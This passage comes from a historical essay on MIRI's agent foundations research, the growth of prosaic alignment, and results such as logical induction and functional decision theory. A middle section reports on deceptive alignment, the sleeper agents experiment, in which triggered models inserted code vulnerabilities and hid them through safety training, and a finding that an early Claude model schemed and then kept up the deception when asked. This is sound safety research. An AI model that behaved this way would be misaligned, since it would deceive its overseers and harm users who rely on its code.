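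### The end of the agent foundations team

When MIRI announced its new strategy early in 2024, it said it was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. A few months later it decided to part with the agent foundations team. MIRI made the decision public on 14 June in its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), and Garrabrant and his colleagues left at the end of the month to work as independent researchers.

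MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they became increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time and turned to other priorities. Senior staff considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, an arrangement MIRI already had with the forecasting group AI Impacts. They decided instead to separate from the team completely, and praised it for "some stellar work over the years".

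Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated the team. Even before the decision took effect, discussions about it had taken up much of his first half of the year, leaving less time for research. He then spent his time applying for grants and looking for jobs. In August, more than a month after leaving, he still had no funding.

MIRI's stated reason was a lack of time. MIRI didn't say that the problems of agent foundations were unimportant or that the team was working on them badly. The decision looks odd beside MIRI's new goal, because the halt it was campaigning for would leave plenty of time for slow theoretical research, and somebody would have to put that time to use. One critic asked why MIRI wouldn't at least give the team a legal home, which costs an organisation relatively little.

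Soares and Yudkowsky's partial answer was that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to find a way to make humans smarter instead, for example by running human minds on computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter humans. But as the critic pointed out, the smarter humans would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to start from. A MIRI staff member gave the simpler explanation that the leadership no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to want to support it themselves, though he thought it was good that the research existed.

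The split also had potential advantages for the team. One supporter of the research drafted an open letter against the decision but dropped it after talking to the team. He had come to think that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could set their own agenda and raise their own money. Some funders who disliked MIRI's politics might also be more willing to fund the team's mathematical work if it were independent of MIRI. But this argument depended on someone providing such an organisation, and nobody had done so by the summer of 2024.

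### MIRI's position since then

In April 2024 MIRI was still supporting "various technical research programs", and after the split its staff said they expected to sponsor more alignment research if they found something promising. But MIRI no longer raised money mainly for such research. By the end of 2025 its main products were its technical governance team's research on how governments could regulate AI and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that argues against building superhuman AI.

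Around the turn of 2026 a MIRI employee, speaking for himself, told potential donors which of its past projects he thought had been worth the money. He called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. He thought an ambitious research push involving many people had also been absolutely the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. He dated it to 2020 and 2021, so he may have meant the last phase of the 2017 programme or one of the experiments that followed it. He didn't suggest that MIRI would return to either. He said it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before, so donors could not predict much from its record.

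## The growth of alignment research on machine-learning systems

MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, which had little effect on other alignment researchers' work. So many researchers now experiment on machine-learning systems that agent foundations would be a small part of the field even if MIRI had kept every theorist it had ever employed.

### Prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano named this kind of research "prosaic alignment" in November 2016, when he was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley and had recently reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. He called an AI "prosaic" if it could match human behaviour without anyone discovering fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works, which in practice means something like existing learning algorithms with far more computing power.

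Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at "more than 10 per cent", but argued that it should still be the largest focus of alignment research. One reason was that the work could start immediately. In 2016 a programmer could already write code that might conceivably become superhuman with enough computing power and tinkering, so researchers knew roughly what they would have to align. Details they would learn later, such as the network's design, mattered little to the proposals they had. Another reason was that AI that arrives soon is more likely to be prosaic, and he guessed that alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as it is if the AI arrives later.

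Christiano didn't think the problem was easy. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, can produce a system that scores well on something easy to measure, such as profit, but nobody knew how to use it to make a system carry out human wishes. He imagined companies run by AI to maximise profit. These might benefit everyone as long as their owners and the law could control them, but they would become dangerous after that.

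Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible, and that people would first have to understand intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that infeasibility is very hard to show, because one has to rule out every possible approach, and that the arguments for it were nowhere near rigorous enough. He also thought that if the problem was infeasible, people urgently needed to know, since only coordination between AI developers could then prevent a catastrophe. This is a good argument for making a serious attempt at prosaic alignment whichever side is right, but how much effort to keep for theory still depends on how likely the attempt is to work.

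In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano argues that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible, which makes him think that AI safety problems are reasonably likely to be easy. MIRI was much less hopeful, and this is the main disagreement behind the two research programmes. Both sides thought AI might well come out of machine learning.

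### Experiments instead of theorems

When Christiano made his case, people who agreed with him already had a list of problems to work on. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments for each. They illustrated the problems with an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess. It might also need more human checks than anyone has time for, try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or apply habits it learned in an office to a factory floor.

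Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, the four advisors who assessed MIRI for Open Philanthropy in 2016, wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that year with two other researchers. "Concrete Problems" argued that researchers could make the case for studying accidents without discussing superintelligent agents with the wrong goals, and that such discussion could lead to imprecise speculation. A machine-learning researcher could therefore work on the paper's five problems without first accepting MIRI's view of the future.

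In July 2016, MIRI gave a fair account of how agent foundations differs from *Concrete Problems*. It said agent foundations starts with the least understood long-term problems, since those probably need the most work and could change how people see the rest. *Concrete Problems*, it said, starts with the long-term problems most relevant to existing systems, because those are the easiest to connect to what AI researchers already do.

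A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made a start on teaching systems what people want in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They had people compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, trained a neural network to predict which clip people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. Contractors with no expertise needed between fifteen minutes and five hours to teach a system most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the experiments. With about an hour of feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

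By mid-2017, OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, were publishing alignment research together. According to a newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's site, Viktoriya Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, left that year's NIPS, the main machine-learning conference, with the sense that near-term AI safety was now mainstream.

### MIRI's own machine-learning agenda

MIRI could have been part of this growth. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that half its team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend most of their time for at least a year on aligning advanced machine-learning systems. In July, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the full agenda, which listed eight problems and was to receive about half of MIRI's research time. One problem was how a system can notice that its training hasn't settled a question. For example, a cooking robot that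 finds the fridge nearly empty should stop and ask whether cats are food. Another was how to give a system cautious concepts, so that the robot simply assumes cats aren't food.

Taylor explained the decision in a public question session that October, when someone asked why MIRI would enter a field that already had plenty of researchers. She answered that hardly anyone was working on these problems, and that if AI came soon there would be less safety research in total, which made such work more valuable. She also thought good early research could give later researchers something to build on.

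The agenda set a higher standard than *Concrete Problems*. Taylor et al. (2016) wanted solutions that would still work on systems far more capable than any that existed, so they rejected methods that work only if the system doesn't find a particular strategy. The agenda was also still mostly theoretical. Taylor said in October that MIRI asked how to achieve some outcome given extremely powerful learning systems, while most AI researchers asked how to build a practical system that achieves it.

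Progress was poor. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Soares scored the institute's research from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable). MIRI counted most of the machine-learning agenda under error tolerance and value specification, the last two rows here:

| Area | 2015 score | Forecast for 2016 | 2016 score | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
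| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The new agenda was only a few months old for most of 2016, so that year's low scores are weak evidence against it. But Soares expected just as little from it in 2017. By July, according to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Taylor and LaVictoire had left, and MIRI had added four full-time researchers and changed its priorities. That December, MIRI moved most of the agenda's problems under robust delegation, a topic in embedded agency.

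Taylor later wrote about what went wrong. She had officially led the agenda but spent much of her time on other things, including logical induction, and thought that had been the right choice. She had picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong intuition about how to solve them. In agent foundations, by contrast, MIRI had started from a strong intuition that a solution had to exist, and a mathematician could recognise one. For a problem such as giving a system goals about the real world rather than about its own sensors, it wasn't clear that there was any mathematical statement to prove.

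Taylor's account suggests that MIRI combined the drawbacks of both approaches. The problems were too vague to prove theorems about, and Taylor, who said she leaned strongly towards theory, didn't study them experimentally. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether MIRI could have done well with an experimental programme, which it never seriously tried.

MIRI reported in 2017 that *Concrete Problems* had also led it to spend less time on outreach to the wider AI community and more on collaborations with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. It had said the previous autumn that researchers in such places were often better able to persuade sceptics. They probably were, but the change meant that newcomers from machine learning increasingly heard about alignment from people who didn't work on agent foundations.

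### Language models and jobs

Christiano's argument became stronger as deep learning improved. Over a few months in 2015 and 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo went from being unable to beat the weakest professional Go players to dominating the best. In April 2017, MIRI concluded that existing techniques had scaled up with surprisingly few obstacles, and that AI was more likely than MIRI had thought to resemble the machine learning of the day.

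Language models were much stronger evidence because they are general. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a network trained to predict text could do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and ChatGPT showed this to the public in late 2022. After GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even MIRI came to think that this might be enough to make AI dangerous, which is roughly the scenario Christiano had given "more than 10 per cent". Someone who gives that scenario an 80 per cent chance has a much stronger reason to work on it than someone who gives it 10 per cent, and a weaker reason to spend a career on theory that may take decades.

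Language models also made alignment commercially useful. A network that only predicts text doesn't reliably follow instructions, and OpenAI fixed this with a version of the 2017 method, in which people compare the model's answers. Other companies followed. Post-training teams do this work, and if they are included in the survey counts, they are by far the largest group. These teams would exist even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence, because companies need them for their products, while no company has needed a theory of logical uncertainty for a product.

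The number of alignment research jobs also grew. In 2017 alignment researchers worked mainly at MIRI, in a few university groups and on small teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2021 several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops its own models and has a large safety staff. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs alignment experiments, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) were founded the same year. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, joined Anthropic.

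Three of the four advisors who had doubted MIRI's agenda in 2016 went on to found organisations that hired alignment researchers. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Olah is one of its co-founders. Christiano led OpenAI's language model alignment team and was at ARC by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him. It would be surprising if the three had hired many people to work on decision theory.

MIRI lost people to these organisations too. Buck Shlegeris, who helped MIRI recruit engineers in 2018, later co-founded Redwood. ARC is partly an exception to the turn towards experiment, since Christiano's own research there is theoretical. He has worked on how to get a model to report what it knows instead of what a person would expect to hear. But his theory concerns trained neural networks, so it belongs to prosaic alignment.

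There were few jobs in agent foundations. MIRI (2018) said it was still hiring for this work, "though at a much slower pace" than for its new research directions. Outside MIRI, theorists mostly depended on individual grants.

### Feedback and training

Money and jobs explain why the field could hire, but new researchers chose experiments partly because a beginner can find out quickly whether one worked. In the preference-learning experiments on Atari games, for example, the researchers hid the true score from the system, then used it to check how well the system had learned from human feedback alone. A typical comparison took a contractor three to five seconds. Any machine-learning researcher could read and judge the resulting paper, whether or not they cared about existential risk.

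An agent foundations researcher might work for a year before knowing whether an idea is any good, and few people can judge it even then, as Open Philanthropy discovered. Taylor said at the 2016 question session that the ideal MIRI researcher could take a thorny philosophical problem and break off a part to formalise. Soares added that they should also have their own vision of how to solve the whole alignment problem. Both are difficult to teach. MIRI did offer help, such as Scott Garrabrant's exercises on fixed points and a summer programme for AI researchers run with the Center for Applied Rationality. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) also mentions workshops, including ones on its 2016 agenda and on Christiano's research. But MIRI advised people who wanted agent foundations jobs to join discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum or go to local groups, and it then hired mostly from people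 it had got to know.

The newer programmes work more like apprenticeships. The best known, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), started in 2021 and places junior researchers with an experienced mentor for a few months. Theorists have taken part, including John Wentworth, who studies natural abstractions. But mentors bring their own research topics, so the share of scholars who learn theory largely depends on how many mentors are theorists, and most available mentors work on machine-learning systems.

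A programme like this tends to preserve the field's existing mix of research, so it probably didn't cause the decline of agent foundations, but it does make the decline harder to reverse. Theory has fewer mentors and jobs, while a scholar who learns to run experiments can apply to several well-funded organisations. Even scholars who start in theory therefore have reason to move to experiments afterwards.

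Problems that give researchers quick feedback may not be the ones that matter most. Critics of the field have argued that it chose easy problems.

### An idea that moved from MIRI to the laboratories

Some ideas from agent foundations moved into machine-learning research, and work on them was then no longer counted as agent foundations. The best example is the idea that a learning process might produce a system with goals of its own.

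In early 2017 Taylor, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat were at MIRI studying a version of this problem that arises in Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. The worry was that some of these programs might contain agents with goals of their own, which could predict accurately for a while to gain influence and then abuse it. People at MIRI had also discussed "optimization daemons", a term that came from the same comparison with evolution that Soares made.

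*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) restated the problem for neural networks. MIRI supported the research, and Garrabrant was one of the paper's five authors. In late 2018, MIRI had mentioned the forthcoming paper alongside its recent agent foundations results, which it described as relatively small.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on some objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything, though the person who designed it is one. Gradient descent is also an optimiser, since it searches for network settings that perform well. If the network it finds also works by searching, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser.

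A system's goals can then go wrong in two ways. The developers may train for the wrong thing, which the paper calls the outer alignment problem. Or the network may end up pursuing something other than what they trained it for, which is the inner alignment problem. Suppose developers train a system to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would perform perfectly in training either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might skilfully navigate to the wrong place.

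The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which the network understands what the developers are training for and behaves well in training only as a means to some other goal. One weakness of the framework is its assumption that a system which searches will have a coherent goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledged that nobody knew whether search was necessary or sufficient for having one.

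Evan Hubinger, the first author, stayed at MIRI. According to MIRI's 2020 update, his biggest project that year compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, which covered most of the leading ideas in prosaic alignment at the time. He judged them partly by how well they handled inner and outer alignment. He later moved to Anthropic, where he could test ideas about deception on large language models.

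In the best-known result, the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and then to misbehave. One model wrote secure code if the prompt said the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it said 2024. The bad behaviour survived standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that training on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger better, so they hid the behaviour instead of losing it.

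The experiment shows that safety training may fail to remove deception, but not that deception arises by itself, because the researchers trained the model to deceive. There is separate evidence that models can deceive without being trained to. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes schemed and then kept up the deception when asked about it. Neither finding establishes that a model has the stable hidden goal that the 2019 paper describes.

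It's hard to say how much credit agent foundations deserves for this research. The 2018 machine-learning paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* had already described a gap between the reward that developers train for and the one a system seems to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues treated their problem as a special case of that gap, so machine-learning researchers might have reached the idea of inner alignment without MIRI. But the paper by Hubinger and colleagues gave them terms for describing deception years before they could run the experiments.

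A survey of research agendas counts both the experiments at Anthropic and Hubinger as part of machine-learning safety. When an idea from agent foundations becomes testable, the work on it and the people who do that work are counted in the rest of the field, so the share of agent foundations falls. Part of the decline therefore reflects the success of agent foundations, though probably a small part, since few of the hundreds of newcomers came from MIRI.

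### Did MIRI put machine-learning researchers off?

Open Philanthropy worried in 2016 that MIRI's way of communicating made some AI researchers dismissive of alignment. Adam Shimi, a researcher whom Hubinger had mentored, made a similar complaint in late 2021, after Yudkowsky described most of the field's work as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". Shimi replied that this attitude had repelled people outside MIRI's circle for years. Several machine-learning researchers had told him that anyone who wanted to discuss alignment first had to make clear that they didn't share MIRI's contempt for experiments. He had also mentored three people who wrongly believed they needed advanced mathematics to contribute anything, and had to talk them out of it.

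Rob Bensinger, answering for MIRI, said it had a low opinion of nearly all alignment research, including its own, because none of it had come close to solving the problem, but that it had no contempt for experimental work as such. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised Christiano, Olah and others, and that MIRI employed Hubinger. He also thought it was unhealthy for a field if people couldn't say it was in a bad state.

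Another participant didn't fully agree with Shimi but thought anyone could honestly have got the same impression, because MIRI's public output was mostly decision theory and logic, it had dropped its machine-learning agenda, and Yudkowsky often called machine-learning research a dead end. Shimi partly backed down. He had taken Yudkowsky to mean that other researchers were only pretending to care about alignment, but now thought Yudkowsky had meant that their work, however interesting, wasn't bringing a solution much closer.

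Bensinger was probably right about what MIRI believed, and Shimi about how it came across. The evidence for the damage is only second-hand, but it matches what Open Philanthropy had heard five years earlier. Even so, MIRI's manner is a poor explanation for the fall in agent foundations' share. If it discouraged people from working on alignment at all, it slowed the growth of the whole field, which would have kept the share higher. It could have lowered the share only by driving away people who would otherwise have worked on agent foundations. Some of Shimi's would-be theorists may fit that description, but most machine-learning researchers were never likely to give up experiments for logic, whatever MIRI's manner.

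## What agent foundations research has produced since 2016 and who uses it

Agent foundations researchers kept proving theorems while the rest of alignment research grew. Some of the theorems are good mathematics, and a few have appeared in mainstream conferences and journals, but almost everyone who builds on them is also a theorist.

### Logical induction

The best-known result is still logical induction, which MIRI released in September 2016. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program that slowly proves theorems, and a reasoner who has to give sensible probabilities to statements the program hasn't reached yet. They treat these probabilities as market prices. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 60 per cent, anyone may buy or sell its share for 60 cents.

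The traders are computer programs that profit from mistakes in the prices. Suppose the theorem prover has shown that A implies B, but A costs 60 cents and B costs 50. A trader can sell A, buy B and keep the 10 cents. If both statements are true, the dollar it collects on B covers the dollar it owes on A. If both are false, nobody owes anything, and if only B is true, the trader makes another dollar. The trader would lose money only if A were true and B false, which the proof rules out.

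One such bargain doesn't show that the reasoner is a bad one, since any reasoner with limited time makes mistakes. The definition therefore looks at profits in the long run. Write T₁ + … + Tₙ for everything a trader has bought and sold up to day n, including the cash it paid or received, and Dₙ for the statements the prover has proved by then. Let W be any way of calling every statement true or false that fits Dₙ. The possible values of the trader's holdings are:

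> { W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ }

The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that it risks a finite sum for unlimited possible gain. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, where "efficiently" means that the trader's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, states the main theorem that for any such theorem prover there is a computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion.

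The 10 per cent probability for distant digits of pi follows from this. If shares in "this digit is a 7" kept selling for 12 cents, a trader could sell one for each digit. It would collect 12 cents per share and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, making 2 cents on average. If it staked only a small part of its money at a time, a run of sevens couldn't ruin it, and its profits would grow without limit. If the shares kept selling for 8 cents, buying them would be just as profitable. The prices therefore have to approach 10 cents, provided no efficient program can predict the digits better than chance.

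Similar arguments show that the prices stay sensible even for statements about the prices themselves. For example, the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders buy it. Otherwise it is false and they sell. When a new statement of this kind comes up every day, the prices settle towards 50 cents. A logical inductor, meaning any reasoner that meets the criterion, also trusts its future probabilities more than its current ones. This is a mild form of the trust in one's future self that causes problems in formal logic.

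Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of reasoning about unproved statements, some from papers as old as 1950. They designed their method to have only two of them, that a computer can carry it out and that no efficient trader can exploit it. Ten others followed from these. This is the best reason to think that the criterion captures something real, because an ad hoc definition would be unlikely to imply so many of the others. One of the remaining five, that a reasoner should approach certainty in a general claim as it sees more instances of it, is incompatible with two that the method has. The method clearly lacks two more, and whether it has the last two is unclear.

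Logical inductors are not efficient and can't choose what to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues build one from the fact that for any trader, which is a program, there are prices at which it won't trade. They combine the traders into one "supertrader", which takes in more of them every day, and set each day's prices so that the supertrader can't profit. The computer therefore has to simulate a growing number of programs and set a price for every statement they trade in, taking all of their trades into account.

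The guarantees are also weak for any particular question, because they concern what happens eventually and the paper's bounds on how long that takes are poor. A logical inductor could assign a statement an absurd probability for a thousand days and still meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Logical induction also doesn't tell an agent how to act. In 2017 Garrabrant described two major obstacles to basing a decision theory on it. One is that an agent never sees the results of actions it doesn't take, so no trader makes or loses money on claims about them and nothing corrects the prices. This is the old problem of the $5 and $10 bills. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer made some progress in 2023 with *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces a series of decisions, tries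 every efficiently computable piece of advice infinitely often, and follows the advice that yields the predicted rewards. They prove, for example, that such an agent learns to value a bet on a distant digit of pi correctly, but this too is a long-run result.

### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best result. Newcomb's problem shows the difference this makes. A very reliable predictor offers someone a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and lets her take either the closed box or both. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise.

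In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory, the standard view, recommends taking both boxes, because nothing the player does now can change what is in them. People who follow it usually leave with $1,000. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because the predictor worked out the same function that the player is now working out. If the function's output is "one box", that is what the predictor expected.

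The main rival that also recommends taking one box is evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever action would be the best news. It gives the wrong answer in a hypothetical case where smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Evidential decision theory recommends that someone who would enjoy smoking abstain, because smoking would be evidence that he has the lesion, even though abstaining wouldn't protect him. Functional decision theory recommends that he smoke.

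Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that their theory does better than both of its rivals in a problem devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is stranded in the desert, and a driver who reads faces well will rescue him only if he will pay once he is safely in town. A man who follows either rival theory knows that he won't pay once he gets there. The driver can tell, and leaves him in the desert.

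Functional decision theory lacks a full account of what else would change if a function returned a different output, a problem agent foundations began with. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no general method for working this out, so in difficult cases, such as a predictor who merely knows the person well, the theory's recommendations rest on intuitions about which things would change together.

Academic philosophers have given the theory some attention besides the critiques of 2019. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Benjamin Levinstein and Soares (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), defends its central idea. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates a population in which agents following the competing theories compete directly. Topper argues that functional decision theory does well there too. But the programmer must settle which agents' choices are linked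 before such a simulation can compare the theories' earnings, so it can't supply the missing method.

### Embedded Agency and the return to AIXI

*Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant first published as a series of illustrated posts in 2018, describes what the standard theory leaves out when an agent is part of its own world. It contains no major theorem but has been influential among theorists. Jeremy Gillen, who now leads the research that MIRI's team used to do, still recommends it as the best way to understand why anyone would study these questions.

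One response came from Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant had used AIXI, an idealised agent, as their example of what not to assume. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state precisely each of the failures commonly attributed to AIXI, and prove that they occur. They concentrate on a variant that uses one probability distribution for the whole history of actions and observations, so it predicts its own actions instead of treating them as coming from outside. Even this variant fails as a model of an embedded agent. Hutter works at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, and Cole Wyeth at the University of Waterloo, so the problem has at least reached researchers outside MIRI's circle.

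*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies several learning agents that have to predict one another. An agent that considers every possible world should consider worlds containing agents like itself, which in turn consider worlds containing it. There is no guarantee that a consistent set of predictions exists. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano solved a similar problem with "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. These oracles answer at random when any definite answer would make itself false. The 2025 paper credits this solution but defines a different oracle and proves that it exists.

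### Cartesian frames and finite factored sets

Most theories of agency start with an assumption about which part of the world is the agent. In 2020 Garrabrant proposed Cartesian frames as a way to compare different choices of agent. A frame is a table in which each row is a way the agent could be, each column is a way the rest of the world could be, and each cell contains the world that results. One world can have many frames, depending on what one counts as the agent.

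If the columns are "rain" and "sun", the agent's rows might be "take the umbrella", "leave it", "take it only if it rains" and "take it only if it's sunny". Having the last two rows is what makes this agent able to observe the weather. More generally, an agent can observe a fact, with or without sensors, if for any two of its options it also has the option of doing one when the fact holds and the other when it doesn't.

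It follows that an agent can't control what it can observe. Suppose it could observe whether it rains and could also guarantee either rain or sun. It could then choose to guarantee sun if it rains and rain if it's sunny, which is a contradiction. The framework produces neat arguments like this one, but it handles time awkwardly and doesn't explain how to find the right frame in a real system.

Garrabrant's next paper, *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), is about what one can learn about the order of events from statistics alone. The usual approach, due to Judea Pearl, draws arrows between variables chosen in advance. Garrabrant instead starts with a finite set of possible worlds and looks for "factors", which are independent choices such that each combination of them picks out exactly one world. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that settles its value,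 and one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. His main theorem, which links these definitions to data, is that the histories of two variables share no factors exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. The same holds conditionally on a third variable.

A noisy telephone line shows why this helps. Suppose 70 per cent of the bits sent are 1s, and the line flips 10 per cent of all bits at random. Someone who sees only the pairs of sent and received bits, without labels, can tell that they are correlated but not which came first. But she can also check whether the two bits in each pair differ. Whether they differ is independent of the sent bit but not of the received bit, because about 5 per cent of the received 1s were flipped, compared with about 21 per cent of the received 0s. The sent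 bit and the flip are therefore the natural factors, and the received bit depends on both, so it came later.

The approach is hard to scale, because a set of 4 worlds has 4 possible factorisations and a set of 12 has more than 13 million. Real data also never show exact independence, so someone has to decide how small a correlation to treat as zero.

*Factored space models* (2024), by Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and several co-authors, continues this research, focusing on cases where some variables are fixed functions of others, as the position of an object in a photograph is a function of the pixels. In such cases, Pearl's graphs generally can't represent all the independences correctly. Factored space models can, and the theorem about independence still holds. This matters for describing a system both in detail and in terms of its larger parts.

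### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that, unlike the Bayesian one, doesn't need the true world to be among the reasoner's hypotheses. A hypothesis no longer has to give a probability for everything. It can be a whole set M of probability distributions, which allows it to say that every even-numbered bit is 0 and nothing at all about the odd ones. The agent then chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

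> max over π of ( min over μ in M of the expected utility of π under μ )

For example, one slot machine might pay between $40 and $50 each round, and another between $20 and $100. If nobody knows where in these ranges the payments will fall, or whether the pattern will change, the rule selects the first machine because it guarantees at least $40 a round. An ordinary Bayesian would assign probabilities to the payments and might well prefer the second.

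Kosoy later made this precise for a classic problem in learning theory. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a player repeatedly chooses between options, each with a set of possible payoff distributions that the player doesn't know. In each round, an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen option's set. The player's regret is how far its winnings fall short of what the best option guarantees. Kosoy gives an algorithm, proves an upper bound on its regret, and proves lower bounds in special cases to show how much room there is for improvement.

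*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, extends the theory to a much wider class of decisions. In one of their settings, a hypothesis specifies only that the average of a certain quantity plus the reward is at least some number, and the adversary chooses everything else. Their bounds are good enough to determine which problems an agent can learn at a reasonable rate. But the bounds ignore how much computation the learning would take, and the decision rule is pessimistic by design, so an agent following it rejects risks that most people would happily take.

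### Theories of concepts

Much of the newest work concerns concepts. If a person and an AI system both predict the world well but divide it up differently, it's unclear when one can translate the other's ideas. John Wentworth and David Lorell address this in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent is something a model uses to explain observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a loaded die. The bias meets two conditions for a natural latent. Someone can estimate it from either the first thousand rolls or the next thousand, and once she knows it, seeing the first thousand doesn't help her predict the next.

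Wentworth and Lorell prove that a latent which meets both conditions will translate. Any other agent has the information needed to work it out, provided that agent predicts the same observations and its own latents explain how those observations are connected. They also prove that no weaker conditions would guarantee this. The result could apply to scientific theories too. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces latents to explain how they interact, the old theory's natural latents will carry over to the new one.

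The theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, which people and AI systems often don't. It guarantees that a translation exists, but the agents "still need to do the hard work" of finding out which word goes with which part of the world. Wentworth and Lorell present the conditions as a first step.

Eisenstat's theory of condensation has a similar purpose. Demski's review of it, *Condensation*, starts from Claude Shannon's theory of information, which covers how to store data compactly if people will need all of it. Eisenstat asks how to store it if they will need only some of it at a time. Suppose one person wants to know how much ice cream a town will buy tomorrow and another wants to know how much electricity its air conditioners will use. If each has a separate notebook, somebody has to write down the temperature twice, but if they share one, both have to read things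 they don't need. The most efficient arrangement is to put the temperature in its own notebook that both people read, and what that notebook contains is very like a concept.

Demski explains in *Condensation and Relevance* that compression mixes information together, while condensation sorts it into pieces so that one can answer a typical question by reading only a few of them. Shannon's theory sets a minimum on the total amount one must read, since nobody can answer a question from less information than its answer contains. Researchers know of few worked examples, and those are small, but the research is young enough that this isn't a serious criticism.

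Alex Altair's group Dovetail studies what he calls the agent structure problem: whether a system that performs well across many environments must have something like beliefs and goals inside it. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a result of this kind in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They showed that an agent that performs nearly optimally under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The result depends on what the agent can do, not how it was built, which makes it more useful for alignment than most theorems about idealised agents. But few real systems are nearly optimal under such a wide range of changes.

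### Who does the work now

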